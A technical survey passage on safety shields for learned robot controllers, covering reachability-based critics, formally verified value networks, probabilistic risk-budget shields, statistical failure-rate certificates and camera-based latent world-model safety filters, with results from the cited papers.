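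*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) reports a test in which a critic's safe labels were much more reliable than its policy. The test simulated a drone with ten state variables in large rooms containing dozens of spheres. A DeepReach critic, trained separately for each room, classified states as safe or unsafe for the next second. For at least 99.3% of the states it classed as safe, some sequence of controls avoided every obstacle. But when the drone followed the critic's own safety policy, it collided from 13% of the states classed as safe. Most of these collisions therefore came from poor actions in states that were still safe. The training budget had been set for much smaller rooms, so longer training might have reduced the collision rate.

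### A condition that tolerates inaccurate values

Lasting safety does not require accurate values. Let W be any function of the state, and let S be the set of states with W(s) ≥ 0. Two conditions are sufficient:

1. Every state in S has a margin g(s) ≥ 0.
2. From every state in S, some action leads to another state in S.

The induction is the same as for an exact shield. The second condition ensures that every state in S has an action that keeps the system in S, and the first ensures that the margin there is non-negative. S is therefore a safe invariant set and lies inside the maximal safe set. A shield that accepts only actions that lead to S, and otherwise takes the action given by the second condition, never fails.

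The proof uses only the sign of W. For the car, W could be 1000 × (d − v²/5), which is based on brakes half as strong as the real ones. At 30 m and 10 m/s, W is 10,000, while the true safety value is 20 m. Both conditions still hold, because d is never negative in S and braking at 2.5 m/s² keeps W constant until the car stops.

The critic that is 1 m too high fails despite being far more accurate. It gives a value of +0.5 m to a car standing half a metre inside the wall, which violates the first condition. Capping the critic at the current margin fixes this, but the second condition then fails because the set still contains the car at 9 m, which reaches the wall at 3.2 m/s under full braking and has no action that keeps it in the set.

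Derajić builds such a cap into the network. The network learns only a non-negative correction, which the program subtracts from the measured margin. The predicted safe set therefore cannot overlap an obstacle the robot has detected, however large the approximation error. This guarantees the first condition but not the second. The dissertation applies the idea to several kinds of learned safety function, and its methods handle systems with up to 13 state variables.

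A low average training loss does not guarantee safety. Suppose a test covers distances from 0 to 100 m evenly, all at 10 m/s. One critic is exact except between 9 and 10 m, where the true value is negative but it outputs +0.1 m. Its average error is only 6 mm, yet it lets the car crash. Another critic is 1 m too low everywhere, so its average error is more than 150 times larger, but it never marks an unsafe state as safe.

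Violations of the second condition also concentrate near the boundary of S, because a system deep inside the set can't leave it in one step. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that these violations become extremely sparse as the number of state variables grows. Random samples are then unlikely to include them.

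### Proving the condition for every state

Yang and colleagues check both conditions with a solver. They fix a shield policy in advance and require its action to keep the system in S, which is stricter than requiring that such an action exist. A proof therefore covers errors from the critic, the discount and the shield policy, leaving only the error in the dynamics.

In a common type of neural network, each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero, so the network is linear within each combination of active and inactive units. If the margin, the dynamics and the policy are also piecewise linear, the check can use a mixed-integer linear program to search all combinations for a state that violates a condition. If no such state exists, the conditions hold everywhere in the chosen region.

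The procedure has three stages:

1. Train the value network on the discounted equation. Yang and colleagues used γ = 0.9, and for a point moving along a line the resulting set was larger than the true one.
2. Search along the boundary of the set for many counterexamples at once, and train the network to exclude them.
3. When this search finds no more, run the solver. If it finds another counterexample, return to the second stage.

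Excluding states can shrink the set until it is empty. An empty set satisfies both conditions because it contains no state that could violate them, but a shield based on it would reject every action. Yang and colleagues counteract this by raising the learned value of states just outside the set that have a positive margin and from which the policy reaches the set in one step. Adding such a state to a valid set keeps the set valid.

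The method produced a verified network for all nine tasks. The table gives five of them, with the share of states that the verified set contains among those from which the given policy is safe:

| Task | State variables | Safe states included | Time for the final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96% | 3.9 s |
| Drone with two rotors | 4 | 91% | 2.9 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 40% | 171.5 s |
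| Robot dog | 5 | 87% | 311.9 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 40% | 5.5 s |

For the model that the solver checked, the false-safe rate is zero up to numerical tolerance. The tradeoff is that the sets exclude some safe states, 60% of them for the cart and the arm. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. Without the team's measures to speed up the solver, checking a similar network for a system with four state variables could take more than two hours.

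He et al. (2024) trained a safety value for the robot dog and used it as a filter on a real robot. From one starting state, this value indicated safety, but the robot then hit an obstacle. The verified network correctly classed the whole trajectory as unsafe. However, the proof applies to a neural network that approximates the robot's motion, not to the robot itself. Yang et al. used such approximations for all tasks with nonlinear dynamics, and their proofs do not account for disturbances.

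Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, verify Q instead of V. Whenever Q(s,a) ≥ 0, two things must hold:

- The present margin g(s) is non-negative.
- The next state s′ has some action a′ with Q(s′,a′) ≥ 0.

The solver can't easily search over every a′, so a second network proposes one. If the proposed action has a non-negative value, a suitable action exists. If the network proposes a poor action, the proof may fail even though a suitable action exists, but a poor proposal can't lead to a false proof.

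Q has more inputs than V, which makes both training and verification harder. The network therefore processes the state in one branch, combines state and action in another, and multiplies the two results. This design is based on the fact that the safety value of many robots changes linearly with the action over a short time step. In all four test tasks, it produced verified sets of size 0.47 to 0.69 on the paper's scale, while ordinary networks produced empty ones. Each task had deterministic dynamics and only three to six state and action components combined. The filter runs without a model of the dynamics, but the proof requires one.

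### Pushing the error to the cautious side

Jang and Xiao change the training objective, rather than verifying a finished network, so that errors tend to make the shield too cautious. DeepReach treats the differential equation for V as an equality. A function can satisfy that equation almost everywhere and still be wrong, because its slope may jump along thin creases that random training states practically never hit. Jang and Xiao prove that, without disturbances, a function that satisfies the equation almost everywhere and starts from the correct margin is never below the true value. Any remaining error of this kind therefore makes states look safer than they are.

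They train a subsolution instead, a function W(s,τ) that meets two one-sided conditions, where τ is the time remaining:

- W never exceeds the margin g.
- Wherever W ≥ 0, some action keeps W from falling as time passes.

The proof is similar to the one for the invariant set. If W starts non-negative and never falls, it stays non-negative, and so does the margin, which is never below W. W also can't exceed the true value in states that it classifies as safe.

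The constant function −1000 would also satisfy both conditions, so training pushes W upwards everywhere as well as penalising violations of the second condition. Without disturbances, V is the highest value any subsolution can reach in a safe state, so the network can in principle approach the true safe set from inside. As in Derajić's design, the network outputs the margin minus a non-negative correction, which enforces the first condition except for a small smoothing error.

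The network takes only nearby obstacles as input, so one network can serve many scenes. During training, the program also searches for obstacle layouts that violate the second condition and trains on the worst of them. This reduced the share of violations in held-out layouts from 0.22% to 0.08%.

The main test used a car with three state variables that moves at constant speed and can only steer. A grid solution supplied the true value. The table compares the method with three others, averaging the share of safe states over five groups of scenes and giving the worst rates in any group:

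| Method | Safe states recognised | False-safe rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural operator trained on grid solutions | 99.2% | 2.2% | 6.85% |
| Derajić's residual network | 99.7% | 0.12% | 1.32% |
| Network trained on the equality | 98.2% | 0.001% | 0.22% |
| Subsolution learning | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |

Derajić's network had the cap but still produced false-safe states, which fits with a cap securing only the first condition. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Jang and Xiao trained their own network for 5.2 hours and Derajić's for about 12 minutes. They also made a cleaner comparison, using their own network and changing only the objective. With the equality alone, the network missed 0.69% of the safe states and collided in up to 0.14% of runs. With the one-sided conditions, it missed 0.89% and never collided.

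In further tests, the method produced no false-safe states in nine kinds of scene. Three other kinds had more than the six obstacles the network can process, so the program merged neighbouring obstacles into larger ones. One of these scenes contained 784 false-safe grid points, about one in 100,000. All of these points involved merged obstacles larger than any in training, which a simple check of the inputs can detect.

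For the drone with ten state variables, no exact value was available, so Jang and Xiao counted collisions:

| Scenes | Subsolution learning | Equality, one network for all rooms | DeepReach, trained per room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few obstacles | 0.004% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| Many obstacles | 0.16% | 0.60% | 0.29% |
| Large room | 0.025% | 0.18% | 13.2% |

With many obstacles, the network recognised only 79% of the states known to be safe. Jang and Xiao do not claim formal soundness, because training only encourages the second condition and does not guarantee that it holds. The method also assumes known dynamics without disturbances. Both tests used a horizon of one second, so even an exact subsolution would guarantee safety only for that second. The theorem does not cover a filter that resets the horizon at every step.

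### Certifying what the shield policy does

Another approach leaves the critic unverified and checks the path that the shield policy produces. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) apply it to reach-avoid problems in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*. Their value function uses sign-preserving discounting, but the network still approximates it with some error, and they warn that training often settles on a poor solution even when the loss is close to zero.

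Their certificate starts with a simulation of the learned policy without disturbances. It then bounds how far the real path can deviate if the system starts within ε of the simulated state and every disturbance has size at most w. After t steps, the deviation is at most

Δ_t = Lᵗ ε + (1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) M w

L is the largest factor by which one step can magnify a difference between two states, and M is the corresponding factor for disturbances. The program subtracts from each margin the largest change that a deviation of Δ_t could cause. If the reduced safety margin stays positive up to some step and the reduced target margin is positive at that step, every state within ε of the start can reach the target safely.

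The bound becomes loose over long horizons. If L is 1.1, an initial uncertainty of 0.1 m grows to 0.42 m after 15 steps and to 1.74 m after 30, even without disturbances. A second version of the certificate solves a series of optimisation problems to compute a tighter region. Both versions ran ten times per second in the experiments.

The test tasks were a race between two drones, with 12 state variables, and overtaking on a motorway, with 10. The learned policy succeeded from 88.9% of the sampled states in the learned set for the race and 99.2% for overtaking. It succeeded from every sampled state in the certified sets. Some failures from the learned sets may have been due to a poor policy rather than an unsafe state, so the number of failures is an upper limit on the number of false-safe states in the sample.

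Real drones also completed the overtaking manoeuvre from 50 certified starting states. Li and colleagues excluded a few crashes that they attributed to weak batteries or tracking system failures, which the model doesn't include. The certificate requires known limits on L, M and the disturbance, and it covers the path only until the drone reaches the target.

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) extend the guarantee beyond arrival at the target by choosing a target in which the system can remain. They construct a small base set around a steady state, such as hovering, and prove that a simple linear controller keeps the system inside it. A learned policy only has to bring the system there. As in Rabiee and Safari's method, a state belongs to the larger safe set if a simulation of the policy from that state ends in the base set in time and without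 failure. Continuing with the same policy from such a state leads to another state in the set, so the second invariance condition holds without any proof about the network.

The policy learns from a safe-arrival value, which is βᴺ, with β below 1, if the policy reaches the base set in N steps without failure, and zero otherwise. With β = 0.99, the value is 0.82 for arrival after 20 steps and 0.37 after 100. Training thus favours quick arrival, which matters because the simulation has a time limit. An error in this value can produce a worse policy and a smaller safe set, but it can't add an unsafe state to that set, because the simulation determines which states are included.

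A quadratic-program filter then corrects the main policy's proposals. Yun and colleagues tested the method on a lane-keeping task with three state variables and a drone task with ten. The drone had to follow a vertical loop that extended above a permitted ceiling. All 10,000 test episodes of each task were safe. The drone's learned policy could return to the base set from 84% of the relevant test states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed policy. Being able to return from more states let the drone follow the loop with an average position error of 0.59 m instead of 1.34 m.

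In a separate lane-keeping test with a longer simulation, the safe set covered 98% of the maximal safe set at one speed, so the method need not be very restrictive, at least for a system this small. The proof assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic, that the constraints are enforced exactly, and that the control rate is high enough to prevent failures between time steps. If the drone's motors are weaker than the model assumes, the real drone can hit the ceiling even though the simulation ends in the base set.

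## Probabilistic shields and statistical certificates

Most of the proofs so far rule out failure completely. On a slippery floor, however, every action may carry a small risk, and a shield that tolerated no risk would block them all. The designer then has to set a limit on the probability of failure, such as 5% per run.

### The probability of ever failing

For such systems, a shield can replace V(s) with F(s), the lowest probability of ever failing that any policy can achieve from s. It equals 1 in the failure set, and elsewhere

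F(s) = min over a of F(s,a)

where F(s,a) is the average of F(s′) over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Low values of F are safe, so the shield's comparison is reversed.

If the model is finite and its probabilities are known, a program can compute F before training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for small grid worlds, such as a slippery path beside lava, and generates the model automatically from the simulator. If the grid also contains an opponent, the computation assumes the opponent makes the most harmful moves.

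The simplest shield allows every action whose F(s,a) is at or below a limit.

### Small risks add up

This rule does not keep the risk of a whole run below the limit. F(s,a) is computed for the safest possible behaviour after a, but the shield may let the main policy take another risk at the next step.

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut at every step. Each shortcut has a 1% chance of causing a crash, and if the robot doesn't crash, it can always drive on safely. Then F(s,a) is 0.01 for every shortcut, and a shield with a limit of 1% allows them all. After 100 shortcuts, the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A limit of 0.01% per step would keep the total near 1%, but it would forbid every shortcut, even for a robot that would take only one in the entire run.

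*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-step example. The last step has an unavoidable 10% risk, and the two before it each have an optional 10% risk. With a limit of 20%, both optional risks pass the check because each has F(s,a) = 0.19, but a policy that takes both fails with probability 0.271.

### No shield can allow every safe policy

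A shield with a limit of zero can block all unsafe policies without ever interfering with a safe one. Heck and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general for any limit strictly between 0 and 1. Their five-state counterexample amounts to the following situation.

A coin toss sends a robot into the left or the right room. In either room it can wait, which is safe, or jump, which is always fatal. The probability of failure must not exceed 50%, so a policy may jump in one of the rooms but not in both. When the robot is in the left room and about to jump, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the jump, it may interfere with a policy that meets the limit. If it allows jumps in both rooms, a policy that jumps in both will always fail.

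A shield can still be safe if it commits to one option, such as allowing jumps only in the left room. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it could not allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. Their program works towards such a shield, starting with one that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of past situations and proposed actions, and permits each logged action if even the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit.

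The program can also build the shield while the robot operates, adding permissions after each episode. Adding them during an episode would break the guarantee. In the example, the jump would look like the first one in whichever room the robot entered, so the shield would allow it in both.

The table shows results for two simulated tasks with a main policy that ignores safety. The limit was 20% for a delivery drone and 5% for a power management system. The per-step shield compares the added risk of each action with a fixed allowance:

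| Shield | Drone: failure probability | Drone: actions allowed | Power: failure probability | Power: actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% | 47.9% | 100% |
| Safest actions only | 0% | 21% | 0% | 77% |
| Per-step allowance | 24.0% | 100% | 47.9% | 100% |
| Built during operation | 16.0% | 54% | 4.7% | 84% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 66% | 5.0% | 85% |

The per-step shield never intervened in either task. It did better in a larger drone model, where the failure probability was 13.9%, below the limit of 20%, and it allowed more actions than the shields with a guarantee. A per-step rule can therefore work well in a particular task, but only an analysis of that task can show that it does.

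The guarantee requires a complete and correct model. The largest one in these experiments had about 87,000 states.

### Passing on a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem of the two rooms by making the main policy declare its plans. Each run starts with a risk budget y equal to the limit. At every step, the policy proposes an action together with a budget v(s′) for each state that could follow. The shield accepts the proposal if

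average of v(s′) ≤ y, and v(s′) ≥ F(s′) for every s′

Since F is 1 in the failure set, a run must reach a budget of 1 to fail. The average budget can never rise, so a run that starts with a budget of 0.05 fails with probability at most 5%.

In the shortcut example, the first shortcut uses 0.01 of the robot's budget and leaves 0.04. The remaining 0.04 applies only to the 99% of cases in which the robot survives, so the new budget is 0.04/0.99, or about 0.0404. After five shortcuts the budget is about 0.001, and the shield rejects the sixth. The total risk up to that point is 4.9%.

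In the example with two rooms, the policy has to split its budget before the coin toss. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but not 1 to both. This split gives the shield the information it lacked. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows the rule stays within the limit. They also prove that, if F is exact and mild conditions hold, the best return under the shield equals the best return of any safe policy. An overestimate of F can also preserve safety, with some loss of return.

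### When the probabilities are unknown

The robust version of this shield replaces each transition probability with an interval estimated from samples. The budget condition must then hold for the worst probabilities within the intervals.

If an action has led to a crash in none of 1,000 tries, a 95% interval for the crash probability runs from 0 to about 0.37%. But a model with 1,000 possible transitions needs 1,000 intervals, and each has to be wider to give 95% confidence that all of them are correct. The upper end then rises to about 1.05%. The shield has to use this higher bound even if the action is harmless.

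Samples alone also can't prove that a transition is impossible, so the designer has to know either which transitions can occur or a minimum probability for every transition that can. The method assumes that the part of the system relevant to safety has finitely many states and that a simulator can sample every action in each of those states.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions of each of three simulated tasks, including Pac-Man, with from 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. The robust shields met the required safety probability throughout, and their returns approached those of a shield that used the true model as the number of samples increased. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no valid shield existed. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed the safety requirement with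 small and moderate samples. Each safety estimate came from only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the main evidence for the robust shields is the theorem.

Systems with continuous states have too many transitions to list. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) instead simulates many short futures in a learned model and counts how many violate the safety requirement. It proves that about 3,000 simulated futures are enough to estimate the probability of a violation to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

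The theorem's condition on the model is much harder to meet. For 20-step futures, the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the true and predicted next states must stay below about 0.000003 in every state. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge this is a strong assumption. The simulated futures also follow the main policy instead of the safest continuation. They cover only the next few steps, so risk can still accumulate over a longer run.

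### Counting failures in test runs

Another approach is to run a finished shield many times and count the failures. If the true failure rate is ε, the probability of no failures in N independent runs is (1−ε)ᴺ. For ε = 1% and N = 300, this is 0.049. After 300 runs without a failure, an engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3/N, so a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. If k of the N runs fail, the bound is the value of ε that solves

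Σ from i = 0 to k of C(N,i) εⁱ (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N, and 1−β is the confidence. One failure in 300 runs raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

This calculation does not depend on how the shield works. If the runs take place on the real robot, their results also reflect errors in the dynamics model, which the formal proofs in the previous section leave out.

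### Correcting a learned safe set

The same counting can correct a critic's safe set. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, repeat these steps:

1. Draw N random states whose learned value is above the current threshold. In the first round there is no threshold.
2. Simulate the shield policy from each of them.
3. If any simulation fails, raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the failed starting states and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

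If N is at least (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), then, with confidence 1−β, at most a fraction ε of the remaining set is unsafe. This bound grows only logarithmically in 1/β, so high confidence requires only a modest increase in N. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, N = 75,683 is enough.

Lin and Bansal demonstrated the method on a car that had to avoid a circle with a radius of 0.25 m. They deliberately trained the critic for less than a tenth of the usual time. The procedure stopped after four rounds at a threshold of 0.37 m. The correction made the poor critic usable, but the shield had to keep extra clearance that was, by the critic's estimate, larger than the obstacle's radius.

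A single failed state with a high learned value can force such a large correction. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) therefore allow some failures and use the formula for k failures in N runs. They tested this on three cars that had to avoid one another, a system with nine state variables. Lowering the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the volume of the certified set by 45%. In one set, 731 of 3,684,118 simulations failed, which certifies 99.979% of it as safe with 90% confidence.

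They also retrained the critic on the simulated outcomes, giving overestimates a thousand times the weight of underestimates. For a rocket that had to land without entering forbidden zones, the retrained critic had a certifiable set at a safety level of 99.99%, while the original had none.

Both methods draw their test states at random from the whole set, but a main policy behind a shield may spend much of its time near the set's edge. If the unsafe states are concentrated there, the failure rate in operation can be far higher than the unsafe fraction of the set's volume.

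### Calibrating the switching threshold

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) use conformal prediction to choose the threshold of a value switch. Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a bound on its next error. They collect calibration states from runs of the shielded system, simulate the shield policy from each, and record how much the critic overestimated the value the policy achieved.

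With 99 calibration states, for example, the threshold for 95% confidence is the 95th smallest overestimate. The overestimate for a new state drawn the same way is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most 5%.

The guarantee applies to one randomly drawn state, so the chance of at least one error during a run can be much higher. Changing the threshold also changes which states the system visits, and these may no longer resemble the calibration states. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge this, so they test the finished system again in complete runs, using the same formula as Lin and Bansal.

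They also tried an ensemble of five critics that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. The ensemble accepts the main policy's action if at least one critic's value is above its own threshold. Otherwise the shield policy belonging to the critic with the largest remaining margin takes over. The test task was overtaking one car while avoiding another, with 50 runs per controller and a permitted error rate of 6% in the calibration:

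| Controller | Calibrated threshold | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | – | 46% |
| Critic 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Critic 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Critic 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Critic 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Critic 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Ensemble, policy chosen at every step | – | 4% |
| Ensemble, policy kept until the danger passes | – | 6% |

The ensemble did about as well as a good single critic, even though it included a poor one. With 50 runs, the difference between 2% and 4% is a single failure. Two failures in 50 runs give a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the failure rate.

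Critic 2 had the highest threshold and the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that this threshold made the shield policy take over in states that were rare in its training. However, the five thresholds are in the same order as the violation rates, so a simpler explanation is that a large calibration error is a sign of a poor critic or policy.

The ensemble's rule also weakens the calibration, because one overestimate is enough to accept an action. Each of the five critics may be wrong in 6% of cases, so if they err in different states, at least one could be wrong in up to 30% of cases.

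### A bound for rooms the robot has not seen

A learned policy can do well in its training rooms and badly in new ones. Sim-to-Lab-to-Real addresses this with a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Call the distribution of policies that its random input vectors produce P₀ before the second training stage and P after it. If the second stage uses N rooms, then with probability at least 1−δ over the choice of rooms,

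success in new rooms ≥ success in training rooms − √( [ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ) ] / (2N) )

The KL term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, penalises changes made during the second stage, because a distribution that has changed a lot may have adapted to peculiarities of the training rooms. Hsu and colleagues set δ to 0.01 and report a slightly tighter version of the bound. Even if the second stage left the distribution unchanged, the formula would subtract about 0.20 with 100 rooms and 0.07 with 1,000.

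The table gives the results for realistic room layouts with 1,000 training rooms. Success means reaching the goal without a collision, and safety means only avoiding collisions:

| | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on success | 0.297 | 0.701 |
| Measured success in new simulated rooms | 0.366 | 0.786 |
| Lower bound on safety | 0.304 | 0.708 |
| Measured safety in new simulated rooms | 0.367 | 0.794 |

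The paper's text quotes the measured rates as if they were the bounds, but its table of results lists them separately, as here.

Adding training rooms mainly tightens the bound. In the simple rooms, going from 100 to 2,000 training rooms left measured success at about 95% but raised the bound from 77.8% to 90.0%. A plain test in 1,000 new realistic rooms would give a lower bound of about 75% at the same confidence, assuming the measured success rate of 78.6%. This is higher than the PAC-Bayes bound of 70.1%, but it requires another 1,000 rooms, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound reuses the training rooms.

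The shield more than doubled the guaranteed safety rate, but a bound of 0.708 still permits collisions in 29% of runs.

### Same conditions, average runs

All these certificates from sampled runs assume that test and operating conditions come from the same distribution. Suppose a car completes 3,000 test runs on dry roads without a crash, which bounds its failure rate on dry roads at 0.1%. If 5% of its later journeys are on wet roads and half of those end in a crash, its overall failure rate is at least 2.5%.

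Sim-to-Lab-to-Real's bound likewise covers new rooms drawn from the same simulated collection. The robot's success rate in the real building exceeded the bound, but the theorem did not guarantee this, because Hsu and colleagues chose the ten test locations for their similarity to the simulated rooms.

The runs must also be independent of one another and of the choice of shield. Ten runs in one room provide less evidence than one run in each of ten rooms. If an engineer tests five critics and keeps the one with the fewest failures, that critic's result is partly luck, so the certificate needs new runs.

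Even a valid certificate bounds only the share of runs that fail, and it can't rule out a failure in the next one.

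## Shields that judge safety from camera images and learned world models

Most of the shields described so far compute the safety margin from measured quantities, such as the distance to an obstacle. But when a robot picks up an open bag of sweets, whether any fall out depends on where they lie in the bag, how the plastic folds and how the gripper holds it. No sensor measures these things, there is no formula for the distance to a spill, and a realistic simulator would be hard to build. The same is true of tearing a wrapper or toppling a stack of blocks. However, anyone can see in a camera image that a spill has happened.

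Sim-to-Lab-to-Real also trained its networks on camera images, but its simulator supplied the distance to the nearest obstacle. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) instead learn the state, the dynamics and the margin from recordings. They call the result a latent safety filter, after the latent state z, which is a compressed description of what the cameras show.

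### From recordings to a filter

Building and running the filter takes five steps:

1. Record camera images and actions, including some failures, and label each moment as safe or failed.
2. Train a world model on the recordings. One part, the encoder, compresses an image into the latent state z. Another part predicts the next latent state z′ from z and an action.
3. Train a classifier on the labels so that its output g(z) is negative for failures and positive otherwise.
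4. Train a safety critic and a shield policy on sequences that the world model predicts, using the discounted safety Bellman equation with g(z) as the margin.
5. On the robot, encode the live image and predict z′ for the action that the main policy proposes. If V(z′) is not above a small threshold, execute the shield policy's action instead.

The robot doesn't move during step 4, so the shield policy can train on thousands of predicted spills without causing a real one. However, the classifier learns from binary labels, so g(z) has no physical unit, and the designer has to find a threshold by trial or calibration.

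### Sweets, blocks and a simulated car

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car for which a grid program could compute the exact safety value. They trained the world model on 2,000 recorded drives with random steering. The filter's classification of states as safe or unsafe nearly matched the exact solution, with an F1 score of 0.982 (1 means no errors). A learned filter with direct access to the car's state did about as well. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a green block without knocking over the red ones. The arm behaved more safely with the filter than with SQRL or a policy trained with penalties for violations, and it could still complete the task. The filter occasionally allowed an unsafe action, probably because the world model mispredicted its consequences.

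In a test on a real robot arm, a person using remote control tried to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The filter overrode movements it classified as unsafe, but one or two Skittles still fell out occasionally.

The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with different backgrounds. According to the project page of Nakamura and colleagues (2025), many of the remaining spills happened because the cameras could not show where the sweets lay inside the bag. A worse failure occurred when the bag's opening was out of view of both cameras.

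### Accidents missing from the recordings

A world model has no basis for predicting an accident unlike any in its data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) demonstrate this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* with a car that must avoid two regions, one of which it never entered in the recordings. When they had the world model predict a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place outside it. A critic trained on such predictions gives a high value to driving into the region.

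Their method, UNISafe, treats unreliable predictions as failures, much as Dyna-SAuR does. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state, each with its own estimate of the random spread. The uncertainty u is the spread of the pooled predictions minus the average spread of the separate ones, measured as entropy. If all the networks predict the same wide spread, u is zero, because the outcome is random but the networks agree about it. The new margin is

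min{ g(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant and ε is the highest permitted uncertainty. Conformal calibration sets ε so that familiar transitions rarely exceed it.

In a car test whose recordings contained no failures, the resulting critic correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. Raising ε by 0.3 reduced its accuracy on unsafe states to 43%. The calibration only limits false alarms on familiar data, so it doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar danger will produce a high u.

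Seo and colleagues then simulated an arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting conditions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
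| UNISafe with plain variance between predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Using the plain variance led to slightly fewer failures, but the arm often ran out of time. In a Jenga test on a real arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the original filter.

### Agreement on a wrong prediction

UNISafe's networks, like Dyna-SAuR's, can agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on ordinary driving and then added a slippery patch where the simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement stayed below UNISafe's limit until the car crashed. The car also crashed with ACoFi, an earlier filter that adjusts its threshold when its critic disagrees with the critic's training target. ACoFi's critic and target came from the same wrong model.

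Cao and Bansal's filter, published in September 2026, measures the world model's error directly. After each step, it compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one that the encoder computes from the new image. It uses the recent errors to choose a radius q and replaces the value of the predicted next state ẑ′ with

V̄ = min of V(z) over all z within distance q of ẑ′

Suppose V is 0.30 at the predicted state but 0.05 at the worst point within the radius. With a threshold of 0.15, the original filter would allow the action and the new one would override it.

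The radius is a quantile of past errors, capped at a limit from earlier calibration runs. In the experiments, the program raised the quantile level by 4 percentage points whenever an error exceeded the uncapped radius and lowered it by 1 point otherwise. This adjustment is meant to keep such errors to one step in five. On the slippery patch, the prediction error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered away in time.

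In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed successful and failed throws with four different filters, for a total of 480 runs. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter prevented many of the failures, while the original filter and ACoFi prevented few. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, about two thirds of a second, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative. The new filter needed about 40 ms per step instead of 18 ms, which was still within the 67 ms available.

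In a simulated task where the arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures when the images arrived late or the model's time step was wrong. However, it often stalled because it treated unfamiliar situations as unsafe, and the new filter completed the task more often.

The accompanying theorem only weakly limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the hardware settings, the limit is 45% of the steps plus 17 more, or 62 steps in a 100-step run, and it holds with 75% confidence. The theorem also assumes that the run resembles the calibration runs, which may not be true once the shield policy starts to act, and it does not cover errors in V.

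### Information that the latent state lacks

Comparing a predicted latent state with an observed one can't reveal a danger missing from both, which can happen when the camera doesn't capture the relevant information. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an experiment in which a real robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the shield had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. A shield trained on colour images failed to lift it in 17 of 20 runs, while one that also used a thermal camera succeeded every time.

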